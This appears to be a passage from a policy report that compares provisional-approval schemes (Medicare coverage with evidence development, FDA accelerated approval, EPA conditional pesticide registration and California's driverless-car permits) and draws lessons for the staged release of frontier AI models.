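Critics of CED also argue more broadly that it keeps approved treatments from patients and seldom produces an answer that would end the restriction. The Alliance for Aging Research's *Façade of Evidence* (2023) makes this case most forcefully and calls on CMS to stop using CED. It argues that patients lose out if they are ineligible for the study, live too far from a participating site or do not want to be research subjects. CMS often limits coverage to particular kinds of hospital and specialist, which the Alliance says shuts out many rural patients and patients of colour. The Alliance also says CMS has sometimes cited these patients' low enrolment as a reason to continue a programme.

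CMS replies that CED generally expands access, because Medicare could not otherwise pay for treatments that fail the "reasonable and necessary" test. It also says it will not use CED where the evidence justifies broader coverage. The two sides are using different baselines. CED restricts access compared with ordinary coverage of everything the FDA approves, but expands it compared with a national refusal to cover a treatment. The choice of baseline also determined whether a pilot looked worthwhile in the worked example above.

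Neither baseline fits every case. Without a national decision, Medicare's contractors often decide region by region or claim by claim, so some patients would get the treatment and others would not. Zeitler and colleagues give an example that favours CMS. They think a device that closes off part of the heart to prevent strokes might not have survived without CED. It failed to meet the main goal of its first trial, although the FDA eventually approved it. However, Zeitler and colleagues' figures support the critics' charge that programmes rarely end.

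CMS has partly conceded that point. In its 2024 guidance, it rejects indefinite coverage, asks sponsors to build interim analyses into their studies, and offers a faster decision once final results are published. It also accepts a wider range of designs, including studies that reuse existing data. But the guidance does not bind CMS, and it sets no maximum duration.

Some programmes also last because the questions they study change. Medicare has covered valve replacement through a catheter under CED since 2012, first for people too ill for open surgery and later for healthier patients. Zeitler and colleagues saw little difference between it and the treatments that had graduated, but it was still in the scheme in 2022. In June 2026 CMS proposed to cover people with a severely narrowed valve but no symptoms if they enrol in an approved study (Susan Kelly, 2026, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage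 expansion for TAVR*). When a product's uses keep expanding, giving each new use its own question and end date may make more sense than waiting for one verdict on the whole product.

CMS has tried three times to speed up the route for devices that the FDA designates as breakthroughs, which are novel devices that could treat severe conditions more effectively. A January 2021 rule would have covered them automatically for up to four years, but the next administration repealed it that November. In August 2024, CMS replaced it with Transitional Coverage for Emerging Technologies (TCET). Latham & Watkins' *CMS and FDA Announce New RAPID Program for Medicare Coverage* traces this history. TCET used the existing national process together with CED. A manufacturer would agree early with CMS on an evidence plan, whose studies have start and end dates.

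TCET had too little capacity. CMS expected to take about five candidates a year, while the FDA had granted 1,246 breakthrough designations by the end of 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage*. Orrick's *RAPID Response* (2026) explains that CMS also joined too late, after manufacturers had designed their main trials, so the trials did not always measure what Medicare needed to know. In April 2026 CMS announced that it would pause TCET for new candidates in favour of a pathway called RAPID.

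Under RAPID, which CMS (2026) put out for public comment in August, CMS and the FDA would agree on which outcomes to measure before a device's main trial begins. If the trial succeeded, CMS would propose national coverage on the day the FDA authorised the device. CMS expects to add CED mainly for higher-risk devices, and it would try to align any further studies with those the FDA requires. More of the evidence would therefore be gathered before a device enters general use. Medicare already supports many studies at that stage. GAO counts 726 studies of not-yet-approved devices that CMS has accepted for coverage since 2015, about six times the number of CED studies it has approved in two decades.

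### Temporary codes lapse unless somebody acts

The AMA issues new temporary codes, called Category III codes, twice a year. Each consists of four digits and the letter T. Medicare sets no national price for most of them, so a clinician may report the code and not be paid.

If a service does not yet qualify for a permanent code when its five years are nearly up, its supporters can ask for an extension by showing that the temporary code is still needed. Otherwise the AMA archives the code. CED programmes, by contrast, continue until CMS acts. The prospect of losing the code gives supporters a reason to gather evidence, but only a limited one, because clinicians may keep providing the service without the code and bill for it under a general "unlisted" code.

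Two AI products followed the usual course from temporary to permanent billing codes. Software that estimates from a heart scan whether narrowed arteries are restricting blood flow received temporary codes in 2018 and a permanent one in 2024. Software that measures the plaque in those arteries received temporary codes in 2021 and a permanent one in 2026. But software that examines photographs of the retina for signs of disease, without a doctor reading them, went straight to a permanent code in 2021. How independently a product works evidently does not determine whether it must first receive a temporary code.

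The AMA classifies AI services by how much of the work the software does. Assistive software detects something clinically relevant, such as a possible lesion, without analysing it. Augmentative software analyses or measures data and gives the clinician a meaningful result. In both cases a clinician must interpret the output and write a report. Autonomous software reaches a conclusion by itself, and the AMA splits it into three levels. At the lowest level, the software offers options for a doctor to carry out, and at the highest, it starts managing the patient's care unless a doctor objects.

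These categories describe the division of labour and do not measure accuracy. An assistive tool that often misses tumours could do more harm than a reliable autonomous one, especially if tired radiologists depend on it. Still, the classification gives insurers and researchers common terms for the degree of human involvement, which an ordinary procedure code does not record.

Autonomous services also fit poorly into a coding system built to describe clinicians' work, so the AMA has considered a separate set of codes for what it calls clinically meaningful algorithmic analyses. These codes would make more software visible in billing data, but would not by themselves require anyone to find out whether it helped patients.

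### What billing data can and cannot show

A billing claim records the patient, clinician, date, place, diagnosis and service, so claims can be used to measure where and how often medical AI is used. For *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (2023), Kevin Wu and colleagues searched 11 billion claims filed between January 2018 and June 2023 for codes created specifically for AI. The FDA had authorised more than 500 AI devices by then, but only two uses, assessing coronary artery disease and detecting diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims. Use was concentrated in richer and more urban areas and in places with academic medical centres.

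No developer's announcement would have revealed that pattern. But the method captures only software that has its own billing code and that someone bills for. A hospital may buy a program that moves urgent scans to the top of the radiologist's list and pay for it out of its general budget. Each scan then produces the same claim as it would without the program. Wu and colleagues' figures are therefore a lower limit on the use of medical AI, and actual use may be much higher.

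Claims can also reveal harm if the harm leads to treatment that somebody bills for. CMS has accepted claims-based CED studies of a spinal procedure and of leadless pacemakers, which sit entirely inside the heart. *Contemporaneous Comparison of Outcomes Among Patients Implanted With a Leadless vs Transvenous Single-Chamber Ventricular Pacemaker* (Piccini and colleagues, 2021) compared about 5,700 Medicare patients who had a leadless pacemaker with about 9,700 who had a conventional one. Within 30 days, 0.8 per cent of the leadless group had a punctured heart wall or fluid around the heart, compared with 0.4 per cent of the conventional group. By six months the leadless group had fewer complications overall. The conditional scheme produced this safety comparison from ordinary patients without requiring clinicians to fill in extra forms.

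Patients' and doctors' choices about treatment can still distort such a comparison. *Real-World Impact of Anti-Amyloid Therapy in Alzheimer's Disease* linked Medicare claims, which do not include test scores, with laboratory and medical records for about 30,000 people who took the antibodies and 90,000 who did not. Over two years, treated patients lost 2 points on a 30-point test of memory and thinking and untreated patients lost 4, which implies that treatment slowed decline by about half. Clarity AD, the randomised trial behind lecanemab's traditional approval, found a slowing of 27 per cent over 18 months on a different scale. The measures and periods differ, but part of the gap may arise because people who can manage regular infusions and brain scans tend to be healthier or better supported in ways that statistical adjustment misses.

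For medical AI the gaps are wider, as the table sets out.

| Question | What claims contain | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Who used the service, where and how often? | Patient, clinician, place and date of each billed use | Records of uses that nobody billed |
| Did serious harm follow? | Later treatments and hospital stays | A fair comparison group and medical records |
| Was the software's output wrong? | Nothing direct | The output itself and a reliable diagnosis to check it against |
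| Which version was running? | Usually nothing | The maker's update log, matched to each clinic and date |

Missing version data can hide a real problem. Suppose a retinal screening program misses disease in 2 per cent of affected patients, and an update raises this to 6 per cent. If a quarter of those patients are screened with the new version, the overall rate is 3 per cent. Someone who sees only the overall rate might think the rise from 2 to 3 per cent came from a change in the patients. If the version were recorded with each use, they could see that the new one misses disease three times as often.

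In the pacemaker study, Piccini and colleagues avoided the same problem by matching the claims to the manufacturer's registrations, which cover every device it sells. A software maker could similarly record the version and output for every use and let independent researchers link those records to patient outcomes, but a billing code doesn't require it to do either.

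## Do conditionally approved drugs get the studies they were promised?

Conditionally approved drugs usually get the promised studies, but often late, and many of the studies never measure whether patients live longer or feel better. The FDA can make a stronger threat than Medicare because it can stop a drug from being sold, not just stop payment for it.

### How accelerated approval works

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in 1992 in response to the HIV epidemic and now uses it mostly for cancer drugs. Lurbinectedin (Zepzelca), a drug for small cell lung cancer, went through every step. To qualify, a drug must treat a serious condition and meet an unmet need. Zepzelca was for people whose cancer had grown during or after platinum-based chemotherapy. The company must then show that the drug has an effect on a surrogate measure or an early clinical result. In June 2020 the FDA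 accepted data on how often tumours shrank and how long they stayed smaller. The company then began selling Zepzelca but still owed a confirmatory study.

That study randomly assigned 724 people to Zepzelca alone, to a lower dose combined with another drug, or to standard chemotherapy. Median survival was 8.7 months on Zepzelca alone and 10.7 months on chemotherapy, according to *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* (Attobrah, 2026). The maker announced the result in June 2026, and the FDA withdrew the approval on 30 September. If the trial had succeeded, the FDA could have converted the approval to a traditional one. Zepzelca remains on sale for another stage of the same disease because the FDA approves each use of a drug separately.

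The withdrawal took less than four months once the result was public, but doctors had been able to prescribe the drug for six years based on tumour shrinkage. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* counts 344 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2024. The FDA had converted 54 per cent of them to full approval, 13 per cent had been withdrawn and 32 per cent were still open. The group, which supports the pathway, points out that 79 per cent of the open approvals were less than about five years old.

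### Why more drugs convert than show a benefit

*Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examines whether conversion shows that a drug works. It uses public FDA data to identify 129 accelerated approvals of cancer drugs between 2013 and 2023, counting each use of a drug separately. For the 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017, which had more than five years of follow-up, it checks whether the confirmatory trial showed longer survival or better quality of life.

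The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs (63 per cent) to regular approval. Ten (22 per cent) had been withdrawn, and seven (15 per cent) were still open after a median of 6.3 years. Of the 29 it converted, only 20 (43 per cent of all 46) had shown a benefit. The FDA converted the other nine even though the drug had improved neither survival nor quality of life, as Hayes (2024) explains in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty about cancer drugs' benefits*.

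This can happen because a confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate measure. Of the 48 conversions among all 129 approvals, 19 were based on survival and 21 on progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Seven were based on response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink, with or without data on how long the response lasted. The FDA granted the remaining one despite a negative trial. Response rate supported none of the 28 conversions between 2013 and 2020, but seven of the 19 between 2021 and 2023. Response rate is also the usual basis for accelerated approval, so a drug can now enter and leave the provisional period on the same kind of evidence.

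A drug may still help patients even if its trial shows no gain in survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues explain that patients in the comparison group often switch to the new drug when their cancer progresses, which makes the difference in survival look smaller. Some trials are also too small to detect a difference. Quality of life could provide evidence where survival is hard to measure, but companies often don't report it. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 102 cancer approvals that the FDA had converted to full approval since 1992 and found quality-of-life results for only 35 of the confirmatory trials. Quality of life improved in 14 of those 35.

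The confirmatory trial may also study different patients from those covered by the original approval. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the final approval was for a different use, most often an earlier stage of treatment. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, warns in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* that this can leave questions about the original patients unanswered. He adds that the FDA gives up much of its leverage at conversion, because it is then harder to get further trials finished or to withdraw the drug.

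### How late are the studies?

A team led by Anjali Deshmukh followed 177 confirmatory trials that companies were required to run after approvals granted between 2012 and mid-2021. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that 54 per cent of these missed their due date. The FDA prefers to judge the programme over a longer period. According to Citeline's *US FDA Argues Very Few Accelerated Approvals Remain On Market Without Confirmation*, only 6 per cent of products that received accelerated approval at least a decade ago are still on sale without the promised evidence. Some of those are antibiotics for inhaled anthrax, which is very rare. Both figures can be right, because a study can be years late and still be finished within a decade of approval.

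Withdrawals seem to be getting faster. Liu and colleagues found that the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 to 3.6 years, while the time to conversion rose from 1.6 to 3.6 years. Part of the fall may come from the method, because the data ended in mid-2023 and a drug approved in 2017 could not yet show up as a withdrawal after ten years. The rise in conversion time is harder to interpret, because a slower trial may be measuring a more meaningful outcome.

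Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite a contrary analysis, in which cancer drugs took an average of 4.3 years to convert to full approval in 1992–2013 and 2.3 years in 2014–2024. The analyses cover different periods, and recent averages leave out drugs whose trials are still running. *Analysis of FDA's Accelerated Approval Program Performance December 1992–December 2021* also reports a median of 2.3 years for its latest decade and notes that this number will change as more drugs convert.

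Among the factors a regulator can control, the best predictor of a quick answer is whether the confirmatory trial has started. In Tibau and colleagues' sample, conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the trial was already under way at approval and 5.6 years when it was not. Withdrawal took longer. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Scheffer Cliff and colleagues, 2025) reports a median of 3.8 years with a trial under way and 7.3 years without one. Nine of the 31 withdrawals in that study happened because no confirmatory data had appeared.

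An early start probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a company with a strong drug has more reason to begin its trial early and to finish it. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion took 2.2 years when the confirmatory trial showed longer survival and 3.7 years when it did not. Drugs that carried the FDA's most serious safety warning from the start also took longer. They conclude that patients and doctors should treat a delayed study as a warning sign. The drugs people use longest without confirmatory results therefore tend to be the weaker ones.

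### What patients gain from earlier access

Defenders of accelerated approval accept that some drugs will fail but argue that the successes are worth it. An analysis by FDA officials, cited by Tibau and colleagues, found that the pathway has brought important drugs to market about three years earlier than traditional approval would have. Someone with a fatal cancer could die waiting that long for a drug.

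Some very good drugs came through this route, including HIV drugs and imatinib (Gleevec), which transformed the treatment of one form of leukaemia. Pembrolizumab (Keytruda) received accelerated approval for advanced melanoma in 2014 and full approval a year later, and it substantially improved ten-year survival. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had gained 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022. That averages about three and a half months per patient, though some patients gained years and others nothing. We can't tell from the estimate whether the same drugs could have reached patients as early with their confirmatory trials further along.

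### Makena

Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA pulls approval of only preterm birth drug* describes how long a failed drug could stay on sale under the old rules. In February 2011, the FDA granted accelerated approval to Makena, a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth too early. It relied on a trial of about 400 women, in which those who received the drug were less likely to deliver before 37 weeks. The trial was not designed to show whether their babies were healthier.

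The follow-up trial enrolled nearly four times as many women, and its results came in 2019. Makena had no detectable effect on deaths and serious illness among newborns. It also failed to reduce early births, the effect the FDA had based its approval on.

In October 2020 the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, and the company asked for a hearing within days. The FDA took ten months to grant the hearing and another fourteen to hold it. *Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) describes a year of preparation that included settling disputes over document requests and drafting questions for the expert committee. The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions on 6 April 2023, about four years after the trial's results and 30 months after the proposal.

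The company, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States, and that Makena might still help women at higher risk. Covis proposed restricting the drug to that group while it ran another study, which it said would be easier if the drug stayed on the market. The FDA's drug centre checked whether the risk factors that differed between the trials changed the drug's effect and found no sign that they did.

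The expert committee voted 15–0 that the trial had not verified a benefit, and 14–1 against leaving Makena on sale during a new study. Its patient representative doubted that a trial could recruit while women could get the drug elsewhere: "I would find a way to get it." Another member instead expected that withdrawing the drug would discourage women from joining a trial.

Several members stressed that nobody had proved Makena ineffective. They were right, and no trial could have ruled out a benefit in every subgroup. The result therefore depended on who had the burden of proof. If the FDA had needed to prove that the drug was useless, Makena might still be on sale. The worked example above also left out how long removal takes. Pregnant women were exposed to Makena's risks, which include blood clots, for another four years before the FDA removed it, even though the larger trial had not found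 a benefit.

### Requiring the study first

Congress changed the rules in December 2022, while Makena was still on the market. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. FDA Law Blog's *When Is a Confirmatory Trial Underway or Conducted with Due Diligence Enough* (2025) explains that the agency can also set enrolment targets and milestones, and can withdraw approval if the company does not pursue the trial with due diligence. Under its draft guidance, the FDA counts a trial as under way if enrolment has begun, the planned completion date is realistic for a diligent company, and there is evidence of progress towards that date. If the FDA requires a trial to be under way before approval and the trial doesn't meet these criteria, the agency intends to withhold approval.

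Companies appear to have responded to the reform. Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that of the 11 novel drugs and biological products given accelerated approval in 2023, all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease, had confirmatory studies under way or complete. But 11 products are a small sample, and the rate was already fairly high before the reform. In the second Tibau study, 75 per cent of the cancer approvals that had reached an outcome had a trial under way at approval, and the FDA had been asking since 2014 for either a running trial or an agreed protocol. It is too early to know how much sooner the reform will produce answers, because cancer drugs typically took three years or more to reach a decision before it.

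The law also created a faster withdrawal procedure. The FDA used it to withdraw Pepaxto, a multiple myeloma drug, seven months after proposing to do so, even though the drug's maker fought the decision. Withdrawals of cancer approvals were already increasing before the reform, mostly because companies gave up the approval when the FDA asked. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six such withdrawals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 since.

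The requirement is hardest on small companies that need revenue from a drug to pay for its trial. Stealth BioTherapeutics makes a drug for Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder with fewer than 150 living patients in the United States. It had planned to fund its confirmatory trial by selling a voucher that it would receive on approval. The FDA approved the drug in September 2025 and let enrolment in the trial begin in early 2026. Such exceptions may be reasonable for very rare diseases, but they let access begin before the study does.

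### Europe's annual renewal

The European Union's equivalent, the conditional marketing authorisation, is valid for one year. To renew it, the company must report on the studies it owes, and once it has provided comprehensive data it can receive a standard authorisation. Renewal, which accelerated approval lacks, forces regulators to look at the evidence every year, but it does not guarantee that a drug will be withdrawn quickly. The EU's expert committee first recommended against renewing Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, in September 2023. The European Commission ended the authorisation in March 2025, after re-examinations and its own request for another review.

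### What carries over to frontier AI

The drug record supports starting the study before access begins, while patients are easier to recruit and the company still needs the approval. Releasing an AI model before its study starts would cause similar problems. If everyone can use the model, there may be no comparison group, and the developer cannot recreate records it did not keep during the first months. An authority could therefore require the comparison group, logging and analysis plan to be in place before the first outside users get access.

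The timetable for drug studies is harder to apply to AI models, because developers often replace a model within a year. A three-year confirmatory study would mostly describe a product that few people still used. The study would have to produce results within months, or follow a series of models and record which version each user had.

The conversions that rested on response rate suggest a second rule, which is that the measure used to grant provisional approval should not also be used to grant full approval. Suppose a developer gets permission for a limited release because its model refused 99 per cent of harmful requests in laboratory tests. If general release requires only another round of the same tests, nobody will have learned whether the refusals prevent harm in practice. The decision on general release should rest on a measure closer to the harm itself, such as how often real users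 obtained dangerous help despite the refusals, and the acceptable rate should be fixed before the limited release begins.

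## What happens when the missing evidence is about safety?

A drug that fails its confirmatory study mostly affects the people who chose to take it, whereas an insecticide that washes into a stream or a driverless car that hits a pedestrian harms others who had no say. US pesticide law and California's rules for driverless cars both allow such products to be used while the evidence about harm is incomplete. Both schemes are therefore closer than most medical schemes to the problem that frontier AI poses.

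### Pesticides on sale while data are owed

A company that wants to sell a pesticide in the United States must first register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The company normally submits studies of how toxic the chemical is to people and wildlife, and where it ends up in soil and water. Before registering the pesticide, the EPA must conclude that it will not cause "unreasonable adverse effects on the environment", a test that weighs risks against benefits.

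The law also allows conditional registration, which lets a company start selling a product before it has submitted all the required data. A new active ingredient qualifies only if the company has not had enough time to produce the missing data, and if EPA finds that use in the meantime is in the public interest and will not cause unreasonable harm. The company must then submit the missing studies by a stated date.

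By 2013 EPA did not know how many products it had registered on these terms. GAO's *Pesticides* (2013) found that officials could not change a product's status in the database from conditional to unconditional, so products stayed in the count after their makers had supplied everything required. Staff had also classified products as conditional when they only needed a new label, which is not a legal ground for conditional registration.

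More seriously, EPA had no reliable way to tell whether the owed studies had arrived. It relied on routine work, such as reviewing a company's request to change a registration, to notice missing studies. A pesticide could therefore stay on sale for years without EPA receiving or reviewing its data. *Yes, EPA Pesticide Loophole is a Mess*, by NRDC, a campaign group that had criticised the scheme six months earlier, cites two pesticides from the audit, foramsulfuron and acetamiprid, as cases of poor follow-through.

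EPA agreed with the recommendations and described how it carried them out in *Conditional Registration* (2014). It first gave product managers a uniform method for recording when data came in and when someone reviewed them. It also reviewed its conditional registrations, reported that the vast majority of companies had submitted their data, and published a table of due dates. EPA said the data supported its original decisions. This is fairly reassuring about the companies, although EPA was checking its own work and did so only after an outside audit prompted it.

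The automated tracking system took much longer. GAO did not record it as in place until June 2024, almost eleven years after the audit. By then EPA had stopped using conditional registration for new active ingredients, though it kept the option for new products and new uses. An authority that let AI models be deployed provisionally would have far fewer products to follow, but it would still need a record of who must submit what evidence, and by when, before granting the first permission.

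### The flubendiamide agreement

In 2008, EPA conditionally registered flubendiamide, an insecticide that kills caterpillars. The chemical breaks down into a substance that persists in water and sediment and is toxic to small animals living there. EPA asked the makers, Bayer CropScience and Nichino America, for further studies. It also got them to make an unusual promise that, if it concluded from the data that continued use would cause unreasonable harm to the environment, they would request cancellation of their own registrations within a week of being told.

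EPA notified them of that conclusion on 29 January 2016. Bayer refused to request cancellation, arguing that EPA's models overstated how much of the substance would build up and that field monitoring had found no harmful levels. In March, EPA's *Flubendiamide; Notice of Intent To Cancel Pesticide Registrations* (2016) began proceedings against four products under section 6(e) of the pesticide law, which covers unmet conditions. An administrative law judge ruled for the agency on 1 June, and EPA's Environmental Appeals Board upheld the cancellation on 29 July.

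The advance agreement narrowed the dispute. In an ordinary cancellation, the company can demand a full hearing on whether the pesticide does unreasonable harm, with expert witnesses on both sides, and this can take years. A hearing under section 6(e) covers only whether the company met its conditions and what should happen to existing stocks, and the law calls for a decision within 75 days of the request. Bayer wanted to contest the science and the legality of the condition, but it had accepted the condition and sold flubendiamide under it for more than seven years, so it could not back out of it later. It was easy to settle whether Bayer had met the condition by requesting cancellation.

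Cancellation therefore came six months after the EPA's conclusion. Makena, whose maker could contest the evidence at a hearing, stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA proposed withdrawing it. In the earlier worked example, an agreement like Bayer's would raise the chance of removal and shorten the delay before it.

Bayer had a reasonable complaint, though. The tribunals never decided whether EPA's models or the field monitoring described the risk more accurately. If EPA was wrong, farmers lost a useful product unnecessarily, and the agreement left them no quick way to find out. A better agreement might name a measurable trigger, such as a concentration in streams, or allow a short review by outside scientists. It would also need an earlier date for judging the evidence. The promise made removal quick once EPA had decided, but by then farmers had been spraying the chemical for more than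 seven years, and a persistent substance stays in the sediment after sales stop.

### Permits for driverless cars

California prohibits anyone from operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as its permit rules allow, according to draft regulations that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV, 2025) published in December. The DMV issues three main permits: one for testing with a human driver ready to take over, one for testing with nobody at the wheel, and one for deploying the cars to the public. Another agency licenses companies to carry paying passengers.

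The permits are a series of provisional categories, and a company uses experience from one level to apply for the next. A California State Assembly briefing reports more than nine million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. Waymo, then the only company with a deployment permit, had driven 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. Even the last permit is not a final approval. A deployed service keeps running unless the DMV steps in, and the agency can restrict or suspend a permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces stricter entry criteria, wider data reporting and more enforcement tools.

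The federal scheme looks more like a typical provisional category but covers less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for how vehicles are built, and a company that wants to leave out mirrors or a windscreen can ask for a temporary exemption. Nuro, which made small delivery robots, received one in 2020. It could put at most 2,500 vehicles a year on the road for two years, and it had to report on how they operated. But a robotaxi that keeps its steering wheel, pedals and mirrors can meet the standards without an exemption, so a company can expand such a fleet without coming under the cap.

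Crash reporting applies more widely. Since July 2021, an NHTSA standing order has required developers of automated driving systems to report crashes that meet certain criteria, and the agency publishes the reports (Kusano 2023, *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles*). According to the Assembly briefing, companies reported 927 crashes in twelve months. That number cannot show whether the cars are safe, because the order does not require companies to report how far their cars drove.

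### The suspension of Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The DMV suspended Cruise's deployment and driverless-testing permits on 24 October, mainly because it said the cars were not safe for public operation and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV said the video Cruise first showed its officials stopped before the dragging, which Cruise disputed. A law firm hired by Cruise later concluded that staff had meant to play the whole video but had connection problems, and that they had failed to mention the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash to NHTSA.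 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

Removal took three weeks, because Cruise could not operate without the permits and the DMV could suspend them immediately. Detection was weaker, because officials depended on the company's video to learn what the car had done, even though the crash happened on a city street and badly injured a woman. An AI developer may hold the only records of how someone misused its model. The Cruise case and the economic models of disclosure both support a rule that makes withholding evidence itself a ground for losing permission.

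### The rule of three

Fatal crashes are rare, so a fleet of self-driving cars may drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. We can calculate how much reassurance a clean record gives.

By the earlier formula for exposure, if each mile carries a small chance *p* of a death, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were large, a long clean run would be very unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the clean run less than 5 per cent likely. The highest value that remains satisfies

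(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Under the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on an event's rate is about 3/*n* after zero events in *n* trials. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the true seizure rate could still be as high as about one in a hundred.

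US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To bring the upper bound of 3/*n* down to that rate, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock get the same figure from the exact formula in *Driving to Safety* (2016), and calculate that 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

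Even 275 million miles is a minimum, since a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if a fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, researchers would have to observe 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles to estimate it to within 20 per cent. Injuries are much easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a fleet's injury rate is no higher.

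Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies cannot show that driverless cars are safe from fatal crashes by test-driving them before release, and that they need other methods as well. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Early release might make the cars safer sooner, but a crash by a car that is not quite ready could turn the public against the technology.

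### What 270 million miles have shown

Waymo has now driven almost that far. By the end of June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver, and Waymo's own researchers found that they had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That works out at roughly 180 crashes, compared with just over 1,000 for human drivers.

Waymo calculates its crash rate by dividing the crashes it must report to NHTSA by its own mileage. For the human rate, it uses police records and traffic estimates from the areas where it operates, weighted towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It then raises the human rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would still be about 74 per cent lower than the human rate.

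Outside researchers have found a similar result over fewer miles. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from a road-safety institute funded by insurers, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents that were not crashes, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. Counting only those crashes, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer overall. The analysis is independent, but it relies on the companies' crash reports and the mileage that Waymo chooses to publish.

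Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. The 275-million-mile figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, and people have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. Waymo's figures imply that its cars have had about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about severe harm in general, but it leaves the death rate uncertain.

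Waymo also pools the miles from all its software versions, because splitting them up would make the results less certain. As in the retinal screening example, an overall rate can hide a bad update, so the company relies on a separate safety review before releasing each version.

### Why California barred Waymo from freeways

The human benchmark in Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, where the company has driven relatively few miles. Waymo began offering freeway trips to the public in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into sections closed for construction. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reports that the trips resumed first in Phoenix.

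The problem recurred on 5 November 2026, when three cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). In another incident, a car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). The bar covers driverless testing as well as the public service, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Waymo said the construction-site incident had caused no collisions or injuries, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets.

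The DMV acted before there were enough crashes to calculate a rate, because a car among road workers at freeway speed is plainly dangerous and repeated incidents showed that the earlier fixes had not worked. It could also act without shutting down the whole service, since Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on city streets. A regulator is probably readier to restrict one use than to remove a product many people rely on, so permission that it can withdraw piece by piece should raise the removal chance. For example, an AI developer might lose permission to let a model act on its own in customers' computer systems, while the model continued to answer questions.

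### Why cars yield usable evidence

Driverless cars are unusually easy to study because their harms are visible, their miles can be counted and their record can be compared with human drivers'. A serious crash leaves damaged vehicles, injured people and usually a police report. With flubendiamide, the harm would fall on small streambed animals that hardly anyone counts. EPA had to infer that harm from toxicity tests and predicted concentrations, which made its conclusion easier for Bayer to dispute.

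The car data still took deliberate work to assemble, since regulators had to require crash reports and IIHS had to discard about a quarter of the ones it examined. A frontier AI developer can count sessions much as Waymo counts miles, and the rule of three applies to both, but many harms happen where neither the developer nor a regulator can see them. Police also have decades of data on human driving, while no comparable record exists of how often people cause similar harms without AI.

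Missing data on how much a system is used is the easiest of these gaps to close, but the robotaxi industry has not closed it. IIHS identified 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving vehicles from Zoox, another robotaxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either because neither company's mileage was available. A provisional category for AI could avoid this problem by including usage figures in the required data from the first day.

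## How has provisional access worked for health software and AI?

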